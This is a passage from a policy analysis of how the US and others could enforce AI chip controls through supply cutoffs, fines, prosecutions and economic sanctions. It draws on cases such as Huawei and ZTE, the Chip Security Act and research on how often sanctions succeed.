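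China makes its own AI chips, so it needs a separate calculation. The usual measure is the H100-equivalent, which counts each chip by its computing power relative to an H100. The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). About 10% of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to China, which suggests roughly 1.5 million there and 13.5 million elsewhere. The last row of the table assumes Chinese factories add 880,000 a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output in 2026.

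| Denied state | New supply over two years | Ratio at the start | Ratio after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example, rivals triple yearly | None | 1 to 4 | 1 to 36 |
| Example, measured growth and failures | None | 1 to 4 | 1 to 33 |
| China, measured growth and failures | None | 1 to 9 | 1 to 73 |
| China, measured growth and failures | Domestic chips only | 1 to 9 | 1 to 31 |

Domestic production more than halves the final gap, but China's share still falls from 10% to about 3%. This calculation leaves out smaller Chinese chipmakers such as Cambricon. It also depends heavily on how fast computing power grows elsewhere. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the world's stock grew by only 50% a year, the state in the example would fall to a ratio of 1 to 11 instead of 1 to 33.

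The loss from being cut off also builds up slowly. A banned training run on the 300 chips with broken seals takes 39 days, and in that time the rest of the world's chip stock grows by about a tenth. Cutting off new chips therefore can't stop that run, and it won't deter a government that expects one secretly trained model to settle the contest. It should matter more to a government that expects to compete for years.

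### Where the supply can stop

Rented computing is the quickest to cut off, because a data centre can close a customer's account in minutes. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how, for several years, Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips rented them in South-East Asia. (BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.) A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this by requiring a licence to supply chips to any data centre, in any country, that gives companies based in China and 21 other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

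The rule also covers chips already installed in foreign data centres if the owner starts renting them to such customers (The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). Companies already renting to them have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). In that time the 300 chips could finish two banned runs. Renting 750 H100s needs no licence, and a customer who did so could finish one banned run in about 16 days. The rule is meant to hold back much larger projects. Its legal basis is also uncertain, because BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its rules and had supported a bill that would have given it authority over such rentals (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)).

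Nvidia and a few other American companies design most AI chips, so the US government can block foreign sales by refusing export licences. A buyer notices when its next order doesn't arrive, but the shortage becomes serious only as rivals install newer models.

Fabrication of advanced AI chips depends on TSMC. American rules keep Chinese companies from having advanced AI chips made in foreign plants, which leaves them with SMIC, China's leading manufacturer. SMIC's best process fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. A company that loses its manufacturer can keep selling until its stock of finished processors runs out, so a large stock can delay the damage by a year or more.

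High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor to feed it data quickly. SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market, and the US government has barred all three from selling HBM to China since 2 December 2024. Chinese companies had prepared by buying more than ten million stacks, which Epoch AI expects them to use up during 2026. The ban therefore needed about two years to take full effect. By September 2026 it was contributing to a shortage in which prices of Chinese AI chips had risen 20–50% in two months, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026). CXMT, China's largest maker of this kind of memory, can produce HBM, but only 20–30% of its output works, compared with about 70% at SK hynix (Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026)).

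Controls on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, take the longest to have an effect. ASML is the only company that sells the most advanced kind, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and it has never delivered one to China. It sells China older machines, which can run for decades. Refusing to sell more of these limits new plants but leaves existing ones running. Refusing to service them should hurt sooner, since they need spare parts and regular adjustment, but every supplier would have to refuse. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from the Chinese memory company YMTC in October 2022, but it kept operating, probably with help from Chinese and other foreign suppliers. Its two plants in Wuhan can now process about 200,000 wafers a month.

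### Seven years of denying Huawei

In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, on its Entity List, which bars companies from sending American goods to a listed firm without a licence. The department cited alleged breaches of sanctions on Iran, so the listing was a penalty as well as an attempt to hold back a rival.

The listing did Huawei little harm at first. Temporary licences let some trade continue, and TSMC could keep making Huawei's processors because it made them in Taiwan. Huawei's revenue grew by 19% in 2019. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department extended the ban to chips made abroad with American tools, and that September TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei, 16 months after the listing. Huawei then sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, so that the business could survive. In 2021 Huawei's revenue fell by 29%, partly because it no longer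 owned Honor.

Huawei recovered in about three years. In August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, and by 2024 its revenue was close to its 2020 peak. It also became China's main supplier of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026.

Counting chips overstates this recovery. Epoch AI calculates that the 1.5 million Ascends are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100-equivalents it expects from Nvidia. Even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges, Huawei's output reaches only 6% of Nvidia's. Other figures are roughly consistent with the 1.5 million. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, says without giving a source that Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in China in the first half of the year. Tom's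 Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports a total that would average $8,000 a chip if Huawei sells 1.5 million, a plausible price for processors this far behind Nvidia's.

Much of the recovery also relied on suppliers that the controls were meant to cut off. Engineers who took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix. Only about 240,000 of the Ascends expected in 2026 use Chinese HBM. Half of all the Ascends expected that year use slower memory, which makes them suitable for only part of the work of running AI models.

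Memory now limits Huawei's chip production more than fabrication does. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would have enough capacity for millions of Ascend processors. But Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the Ascend 950DT, the version with the fastest memory, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. That is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek plans to use them to run models. When it tried to train a model on Ascend chips, it could not finish even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia.

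Huawei does better with whole systems than with single chips. It links thousands of weaker processors, and software written for them could improve as more Chinese developers use it. Epoch AI considers this a real strength but has seen too few results from working systems to conclude that it makes up for the weaker hardware.

The Huawei case shows that cutting off supplies can set a large company back by years, provided that the ban covers foreign suppliers too. It shows much less about deterrence, because Washington never gave Huawei a clear way to regain its supplies by changing its conduct, though it gave one to ZTE, a smaller Chinese company.

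### Denial without an offence

The United States further restricted China's chip supply in late 2026, but none of the new measures was a response to tampering with a governed chip.

Trump had moved the other way a year earlier, when he agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, an improved version of the H100. The Commerce Department began considering licences case by case in January 2026. Shipments to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's US sales, and each carried a 25% tariff (Esposito and Sergi, 2026, *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft*). Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s.

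Then the Chinese government held back the imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Together they have about two thirds of the computing power of all the Ascend chips Epoch AI expects for the year. On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in the previous quarter and had stopped shipping them. It gave no reason. Treasury Secretary Bessent said China had placed few orders because it was trying to build its own industry (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

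Congressional leaders agreed in December to put two further restrictions into the annual defence bill, along with the Chip Security Act. Eastland reported that the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China, for at least 18 months, of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. The version a House committee approved in January would also give Congress 30 days to review and block licences for less powerful chips.

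The MATCH Act would have American officials negotiate with allies for matching controls on chipmaking machines and then impose controls on foreign companies. The version introduced in April gave allies 150 days to comply and covered the older lithography machines that ASML still sells to China (Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026)). The bill now requires American permission to service restricted machines, which it previously banned. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so both acts will probably become law.

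These measures make it harder to use supply denial as a penalty, because a loss deters a violator only if it could have avoided that loss by complying. In the calculation above, China would have about 10.1 million H100-equivalents after two years if it kept its 10% share, and 2.9 million if it were limited to its own chips. Denying imports would therefore deprive China of 7.2 million H100-equivalents, but threatening to do so has no deterrent effect if the United States will refuse the imports even if China complies.

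China still had something to lose in 2026. The bank Jefferies estimated that the remote-access rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44–62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That suggests how much computing Chinese customers were renting abroad. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*). ASML also expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. But the United States can't threaten to cut off supplies that it has already withdrawn for other reasons.

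Negotiators could make a cutoff a credible threat again by resuming the supply of chips. An agreement might promise each compliant member a yearly quota of good chips, all with working safeguards, and end the quota after a finding of tampering. The H200 licences were a rough version of this, but they didn't tie a cutoff to such a finding. The threat would work only if the Chinese government wanted the chips more than it did in 2026 and believed the promise. A president can't reliably promise several years of supply if Congress can block each licence.

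Cutting off new chips is a much stronger threat against countries with no AI chip industry. Countries other than the United States and China have received about 18% of the computing power added since 2022, mostly on imported chips. A Gulf state or South-East Asian country with large data centres would be close to the second row of the table. The November rule already requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so Washington has a procedure for withholding those chips.

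A supplier is more likely to carry out the threat if doing so would cost it little. Nvidia said the remote-access rule would not reduce its total revenue, because its backlog of orders was large enough that other customers would take the chips. While chips are this scarce, refusing one buyer costs the seller little. ASML would find it harder to replace a fifth of its sales. China's commerce ministry has also promised countermeasures against the new rule, and it controls exports of rare earths that chipmakers need.

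### Stockpiles and substitutes

A state that expects to lose its supply of chips can stockpile them beforehand, as Chinese companies did with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Their stockpile would support one to two million Huawei Ascend chips, so it reduced the ban's effect for most of 2025 and 2026.

Stockpiling finished chips is harder, because the holder has to keep up with growth elsewhere. The state in the first example would need about 8.2 units at the start, instead of one, to keep its ratio of 1 to 4 through two years of denial. It would have to buy seven times its existing stock before it broke the rules, and its suppliers would notice. Old parts also may not fit new designs. For example, much of the Samsung memory in the Chinese reserve suits the 910C but not the 950DT. A stockpile is more useful to a state that needs only a few weeks of computing for one model, but denial would hardly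 have deterred that state.

The more serious problem is that countries cut off from American chips could learn to do without them. A former congressman writing in Townhall recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, advertised as free of those rules, and the American industry lost business. He expects stricter chip controls to have the same result.

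The comparison is fair about the incentive but weaker about the timing. European companies already knew how to build satellites in 1998, whereas no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume. Epoch AI doubts that China will produce its own advanced lithography machines before 2030. In its optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei would make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, more than 13 times its output in 2026 but less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

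The Chinese government would probably pursue independence in chips whatever the United States threatened. It was promoting domestic chips before Huawei's listing, and it held back the H200s when it could have had them. American bans have still helped that effort by giving Huawei customers who would have preferred Nvidia.

A threat to cut off only violators should give other buyers less reason to look for substitutes, but only if they trust that compliance will protect their supply. Since 2022 the United States has repeatedly changed what it will sell to China, mostly for reasons unrelated to what any particular buyer did with its chips. Chinese companies that followed every rule lost access to Blackwell chips along with those that smuggled them. To make compliance worthwhile, an agreement would have to guarantee supply to members in good standing and limit any cutoff to a stated period after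 a finding of a violation. Negotiators would also have to move quickly, because each year of growth in Chinese chip production makes the guarantee less valuable to China.

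## Fines, prosecutions and export bans against companies

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already provides penalties for proven violations of US export law, and most of them end after a fixed time. The US government can impose them without another country's consent or a UN vote.

A person who wilfully breaks the export rules faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Civil fines don't require proof of intent. BIS, the bureau that runs export controls, can fine a company up to a flat amount per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* (2026) lists the flat amount as $374,474, which is the greater of the two for sales under about $187,000, roughly the price of six H100s. The flat amount normally rises with inflation each year, but it stayed at its 2025 level in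 2026 because a government shutdown prevented publication of the October 2025 price index, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026).

BIS can also issue a denial order, which binds suppliers as well as the company it names. Nobody may sell the company goods subject to US export rules or service such goods it already has. The rules cover many foreign products made with American technology, so suppliers in other countries must obey too. BIS can issue a temporary 180-day order without hearing the company first if this is needed to prevent an imminent violation.

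### ZTE

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, shipped about $32 million of American goods to Iran without licences between 2010 and 2016 and hid the trade from investigators. In March 2017 it agreed to plead guilty and accept penalties of $1.19 billion. It paid $892 million, about 28 times the value of the goods. BIS suspended the other $300 million, along with a seven-year denial order, on condition that ZTE kept to the settlement.

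ZTE had told BIS that it was disciplining 39 employees involved in the scheme. In early 2018 it admitted paying nearly all of them their bonuses. On 15 April BIS activated the denial order. BIS didn't have to prove the original offence again, because ZTE had already agreed that the order could take effect if it broke its promises.

ZTE depended on American suppliers for phone processors, optical parts and software. On 9 May, 24 days after the order, it announced that its main operations had stopped. The order also hurt ZTE's suppliers. Acacia Communications, an American maker of optical parts, had earned 30% of its revenue from ZTE and lost about a third of its share value in a day.

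On 13 May, during trade negotiations between the US and China, President Trump wrote on Twitter that he and Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE back into business because "too many jobs in China" had been lost. In June ZTE accepted a new settlement under which it paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior managers, and agreed to ten years of supervision by a compliance team chosen by BIS. The settlement also included a new denial order, suspended for the same ten years. The Senate passed a defence bill that would have restored the ban, but the final version left out that provision. BIS lifted the original order on 13 July, after 89 days.

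ZTE's two settlements still cost it about $1.9 billion, or 59 times the value of the goods sent to Iran, and it lost about $1 billion in 2018 before returning to profit in 2019. Trump's intervention removed only the threat to its survival, but that is the part of the penalty a large company would fear most. As in the earlier worked example, the heavier penalty was harder to carry out. A company backed by a powerful government can now expect a similar rescue, while a small company without such backing has less reason to expect one.

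### What the fines cost

The largest recent cases against chip-industry suppliers ended in fines, without an active denial order.

| Company | Goods and recipient | Value shipped | Penalty | Penalty divided by value | First shipment to penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | Hard drives to Huawei | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 0.27 | 2 years 8 months |
| Cadence, 2025 | Chip-design tools to a Chinese military university | $45 million | $141 million | 3.1 | 10 years 5 months |
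| Applied Materials, 2026 | Chipmaking machines to SMIC | $126 million | $252 million | 2.0 | About 5 years |
| TSMC | Processors that reached Huawei | Probably $500 million or more | None known by December 2026 | None | More than 2 years so far |

Cadence paid more than twice the value of the transactions because it pleaded guilty to a crime and faced criminal as well as civil penalties. Applied Materials, which sent its machines through South Korea, paid the civil maximum.

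Seagate's case shows how likely a fine must be to deter a company. BIS estimated that the $300 million fine was more than twice Seagate's net profit on the drives, so the profit was less than $150 million. If it was close to $150 million, a company considering the same sales would break even on average if it had a 50% chance of being fined. But BIS let Seagate pay in 20 quarterly instalments. At a discount rate of 10% a year, and with about two years between the sales and the settlement, those payments were worth about $195 million at the time of the sales. The chance of a fine would then have to exceed 77% to deter the company. If inspectors caught 80% of offenders, 96% of those caught would have to be fined.

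A fine of twice the transaction's value is a much stronger deterrent. A seller with a 30% profit margin is deterred by a 15% chance of paying it promptly, or a 24% chance of paying it five years later.

Seagate had not hidden its sales, however. It said publicly in 2020 that it saw no restriction on supplying Huawei, even though its two competitors had stopped. It took a risk on its own reading of a complicated rule, and BIS may have fined it less than it would have for deliberate concealment. Tampering would usually be more like the Cadence case, in which some of the company's employees knew that the customer was using a false name.

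The TSMC case began in October 2024, when the company's processors were found in Huawei's AI chips. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had ordered the processors, and TSMC stopped supplying it. The US government put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. Reuters reported that April that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. If the penalty were twice the value of the shipments, they would have been worth at least $500 million. No settlement appears to have been reached by December 2026. The United States relies on TSMC for most of its advanced AI chips and wants it to keep building plants in Arizona, so officials have reasons to be lenient, but weak evidence could also explain the lack of a settlement. TSMC says it did not knowingly supply Huawei.

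### Prison for smugglers

Prosecutors rely more on prison than on fines because an established company can absorb a fine, and a smuggler can hide the money or let a front company go bankrupt.

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting Nvidia processors to China. One was a co-founder of the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A Russian news report, *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026), puts the value of the servers at about $2.5 billion. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself.

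The alleged method was close to tampering. According to the Washington Examiner editorial *Pass the Chip Security Act*, the defendants set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels. An inspector who counted boxes and read serial numbers could have found nothing wrong. A dummy server would fail a location check because it has no secret key.

The same editorial describes charges announced on 25 March against two Americans and a Chinese national over 600 restricted Nvidia chips worth $170 million. That is about $283,000 each, so the "chips" were probably whole servers. In an earlier case, a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to his part in a scheme that exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. He faced up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors said others in the network had replaced Nvidia's labels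 with those of an invented brand.

Sentences in older cases fell well short of the 20-year maximum. In 2021 a judge gave Yi-Chi Shih, an electrical engineer in Los Angeles, five years and three months for a scheme to send China chips with military uses. Nikolay Goltsev, who shipped electronics to Russia through companies in New York, got three years and four months in January 2025. Such sentences should still deter a middleman with a home and family in the United States, but they do much less to deter organisers who never go there, and a network can replace a middleman. Smugglers have moved chips on a large scale despite the risk. The office of Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with deals of more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

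### Nvidia under scrutiny

Nvidia came under pressure in late 2026 over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips. C4ADS, a non-profit research group, linked Megaspeed to $4.6 billion of hardware purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. American and Singaporean authorities have investigated Megaspeed for suspected smuggling. The company denies wrongdoing.

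In November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting to affairs, including one with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials have linked to Chinese intelligence. He returned after 11 days with Trump's help. He says he does not believe she was a spy, and the Chinese government calls the allegation unfounded.

At a Senate hearing on 3 December, Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, but he blamed customers several steps down the supply chain and denied that Nvidia had broken the law. He said Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating, as was the Justice Department, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A year earlier he had told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion", and senators quoted this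 back to him.

Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025, long before the hearing. Huang told the senators that Teter did so after some Megaspeed staff had objected to an inspection. Teter treated obstruction as reason enough to stop sales, much as Baker and colleagues suggest for an AI agreement, and he needed no court or formal finding. But Huang had heard of government investigations into Megaspeed sometime in 2024, so even this private cutoff came months after the first warning. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reported that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after hearing Teter's testimony that Nvidia's controls had probably been those of a video-game chip company.

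The scandal cut Nvidia's market value by $1.5 trillion, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*. If Nvidia had sold Megaspeed all $4.6 billion of hardware illegally, which nobody has shown, a civil fine of twice the value would be $9.2 billion, or 0.6% of that loss. Investors can evidently punish a company far more severely than BIS can. But they were reacting to an espionage story and the loss of a chief executive as well as to smuggling, so other companies can't infer from Nvidia's loss what a violation alone would cost them.

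### The Chip Security Act

The affair helped build support for the Chip Security Act. Eastland reported that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval for adding it to the annual defence bill shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. The final text was not yet public in early December.

Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a detailed version for the House defence bill in June. It would require every advanced data-centre chip sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether someone has illegally diverted it to a forbidden country. The Commerce Department could accept any of several mechanisms:

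- regular audits or stock counts at the buyer's site;
- regular statements from a trusted company, usually American, that has secure control of the chips and can account for all of them;
- a location check run by software or firmware;
- other methods that give significant confidence that the chip has not gone astray.

The choice matters a lot for detection, since the alleged dummy servers might have passed a stock count. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, adds that the bill provides only for "periodic" audits, so an owner might know when to expect them and move the evidence. She is not a lawyer, but her point is sound, and Commerce could fix the problem by making some audits unannounced.

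If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, Huizenga's deadlines would fall as follows:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Proposed rule | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule, with mechanisms required on exports | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Study of stronger mechanisms, including resistance to tampering | 2 years | December 2028 |
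| Stronger mechanisms, if Commerce decides to require them | 2 more years | December 2030 |

The original bill of May 2025 allowed only 180 days to introduce the first mechanisms. The requirement would apply only when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad, so it would apparently not cover chips already installed in a foreign data centre until somebody moved or resold them.

The wording on tampering has weakened. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March, which Rehman quotes, said the final rule must include a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when there is evidence that somebody disabled, faked or bypassed the mechanism. Huizenga's version says only that the rule "may include" this duty. Both versions allow reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first, which protects honest operators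 from a faulty update but also gives a tamperer time to make up an excuse.

Any breach of the act or its rules would count as a breach of the Export Control Reform Act and carry the same fines and prison terms. But Huizenga's text does not itself forbid a chip's owner from tampering with it, so Commerce would have to add a ban to the rule or to export licences. Commerce could also waive the requirements, after 30 days' notice to Congress, if it decided that they put too great a burden on American competitiveness, conflicted with national security, and left it unable to deal with competing foreign chips through its other export powers.

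Suppose the 300 chips with broken seals were in a foreign data centre and Commerce had banned tampering. The chips cost about $9.4 million, so if BIS treated them as one transaction, the maximum civil fine would be about $19 million. In the earlier example, a year of secret work was worth $87,600 per chip to the owner, or $26 million for all 300, so even the certainty of paying the maximum would not deter the owner. If BIS instead counted each chip as a separate violation, the maximum would rise to $112 million, and a 24% chance of paying it would be enough to deter the owner. Commerce should therefore specify in the rule how BIS will count violations.

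### Informants and Nvidia's own checks

Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, is meant to catch more offenders by paying informants 10–30% of the fines collected with their help. The Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House. For the Applied Materials fine, the payment would have been $25 million to $76 million. BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure website for tips and would have to open an investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible tip. Employers could not dismiss or harass staff who lawfully reported violations.

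Rewarding and protecting whistleblowers should work best against large companies, which have many employees who know what happened and enough money to pay large fines. It would work less well against a smuggling ring, because a front company with no money can't pay the fine that would fund the reward. An engineer in China who reported tampering would also risk arrest there, and American employment law can't prevent that.

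Nvidia has told "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to install its location software, Fleet Intelligence, outside the United States. It announced this on 30 November, a day before Huang's first closed session with House members. The customer installs a program that reads data from its servers and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The software can't switch a chip off, but on Nvidia's two newest generations of chips it can confirm cryptographically that the components are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration. These checks could expose some tampering, though perhaps not the theft of a chip's secret key.

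Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 processors at the end of November, at most a few per cent of the world's AI chips. Nvidia has not disclosed a start date for the new requirement or a penalty for ignoring it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia had already made the software a condition of official partner status for South-East Asian companies, so an obvious penalty would be to withdraw that status and the preferred access to chips that comes with it. While chips are scarce, losing that access could hurt a neocloud sooner than a government fine, which took between three and ten years in the cases above.

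### Out of reach

In all three cases that ended in fines, the seller paid the fine, and the buyers (Huawei, a Chinese military university and SMIC) kept what they had received. Fining sellers makes other sellers more careful, which raises buyers' costs, but it doesn't make buyers comply.

American courts can seize money in American banks and imprison people who enter the United States or a country that will extradite them. China does not extradite its citizens. BIS struggles to keep up with new front companies. In September 2025 it extended its export bans to businesses at least half owned by companies already subject to them, but it suspended this rule two months later in a trade truce with China.

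If the owner of the 300 chips were a Singapore company with American lenders and executives who travel, these penalties could ruin it. They would mean little to a Chinese defence ministry, or to a laboratory that the ministry supplied and protected. ZTE was vulnerable in 2018 because it bought American parts every week. Huawei is already on the Entity List, so it would lose much less from a denial order.

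## How well economic sanctions work against large economies

When a government shelters an offending company, or is itself the offender, other governments can still punish the country's whole economy. They can refuse to trade with it, freeze its money abroad or shut its banks out of their financial systems. Estimates from studies of how often such sanctions change a government's conduct range from 4% to 56%.

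### Why the counts disagree

The best-known count of how often sanctions succeed is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), which covers 204 attempts that began between 1914 and 2000. It scores each attempt from 1 to 4 on two measures: how far the sanctioning governments achieved their goal, and how much the sanctions contributed. An attempt counts as a success if the product of the two scores is at least 9, so a partly achieved goal is enough if sanctions helped substantially. By this standard, 70 attempts (34%) succeeded.

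Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, rechecked the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition. He accepted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of what the other side wanted, did so after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and had no better explanation for conceding. Five cases passed, about 4% of the 115. Pape attributed 18 of the others to force. He credited guerrillas, for example, with ending white minority rule in Rhodesia in 1979, 14 years after sanctions began. Of the remaining 17, he found no real concession in eight, classed six as trade disputes and thought three unclear.

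Pape didn't recheck the 75 failures, so his recount could only lower the number of successes. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the original researchers, disputed the recount, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

Both counts consist almost entirely of sanctions that governments imposed. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) also includes threats that nobody carried out, for a total of 1,412 cases, of which 1,024 have known outcomes.

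| What counts as success | Share of all cases | Share of cases with a known outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The target gives way, fully or partly | 27% | 38% |
| The outcome favours the sanctioning side | 32% | 44% |
| The target gives way or negotiates a settlement | 41% | 56% |

Nearly half of these cases are trade disputes, which Pape excludes because a government that yields over tariffs is only deciding how to make the most money. *The Global Sanctions Data Base* (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025) is the largest collection, with 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023, and leaves out threats. Exel Magazine puts the success rate of the sanctions in it at 30–50%.

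The figures differ mainly because the researchers asked different questions. Pape's figure is the better guide to what sanctions achieve alone, while Hufbauer and colleagues' figure shows how often they help as part of a wider campaign. Sanctions also succeed more often when the goal is modest. Hufbauer and colleagues found success in 51% of attempts to win modest changes, such as the release of a prisoner, but in only about 30% of attempts to weaken a country's military or change another major policy. Making a government repair broken seals on 300 chips would be a modest change, while making it give up a model it considers vital to its security would be a major one.

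These rates measure how often a government changes course after a threat or a penalty, not r, the chance that a penalty follows detection. A sanction that doesn't change a government's course can still do enough economic harm to deter others.

### The successes that leave no record

Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, explains why imposed sanctions are a misleading sample for judging how well sanctions work. When one government threatens another with sanctions and the target refuses to yield, the first must impose them or back down. Sanctions hurt both sides, so a target that would eventually yield does better to yield at once, and a government that wouldn't carry out its threat has no reason to make it. If each side knew the other's resolve, no government would ever impose sanctions.

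In practice, one side may misjudge the other. Rivals that expect many future disputes may also each fear that any concession will weaken them in the next one. Sanctions are therefore imposed mostly in cases where concessions are hard to win.

Drezner tested this on 195 disputes in which the United States threatened other countries over trade barriers, workers' rights or the environment. He chose these subjects because American procedures put the threats on record, while governments often keep threats over security secret.

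| Subject | Disputes that ended as threats | Success rate | Disputes with sanctions imposed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade barriers | 71 | 56% | 15 | 33% |
| Workers' rights | 26 | 58% | 7 | 0% |
| Environment | 38 | 92% | 38 | 53% |
| All | 135 | 67% | 60 | 42% |

Morgan and colleagues' data show the same pattern, though less strongly. If settlements count as successes, threats alone succeeded in about 46% of cases, compared with about 37% for sanctions that were imposed.

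If a rule were announced before anyone tampered, even more of its successes would go uncounted. Suppose 100 governments want to unlock their chips and an announced sanction deters 60 of them. The other 40 go ahead, and ten of those back down after being punished. Counting only imposed sanctions would give a success rate of 25%, although the rule had prevented or reversed 70 violations. But if only 40 governments had wanted to unlock their chips, the visible record would be the same and the rule would have deterred no one.

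Even a database of threats can't separate these two possibilities. When a standing law threatens every country with sanctions for some offence, Morgan and colleagues record a case only if a country breaks that law. They do this for a good reason, because counting every country that complied would greatly exaggerate the effect of threats. But it means that a chip rule every country obeyed would not appear in their data.

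### Nuclear programmes that never started

The political scientist Nicholas Miller looked for cases in which the threat of sanctions had deterred countries from seeking nuclear weapons. From 1976 the United States made economic and military support conditional on forgoing them. According to Brown University's page on Miller, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since.

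Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) concludes that sanctions deterred governments from starting nuclear weapons programmes but did not halt those already under way. In *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), he found the deterrent effect among countries that depended on the United States. He also found, in case studies of Taiwan and Pakistan, that a credible threat can stop even an existing programme if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated how likely sanctions were.

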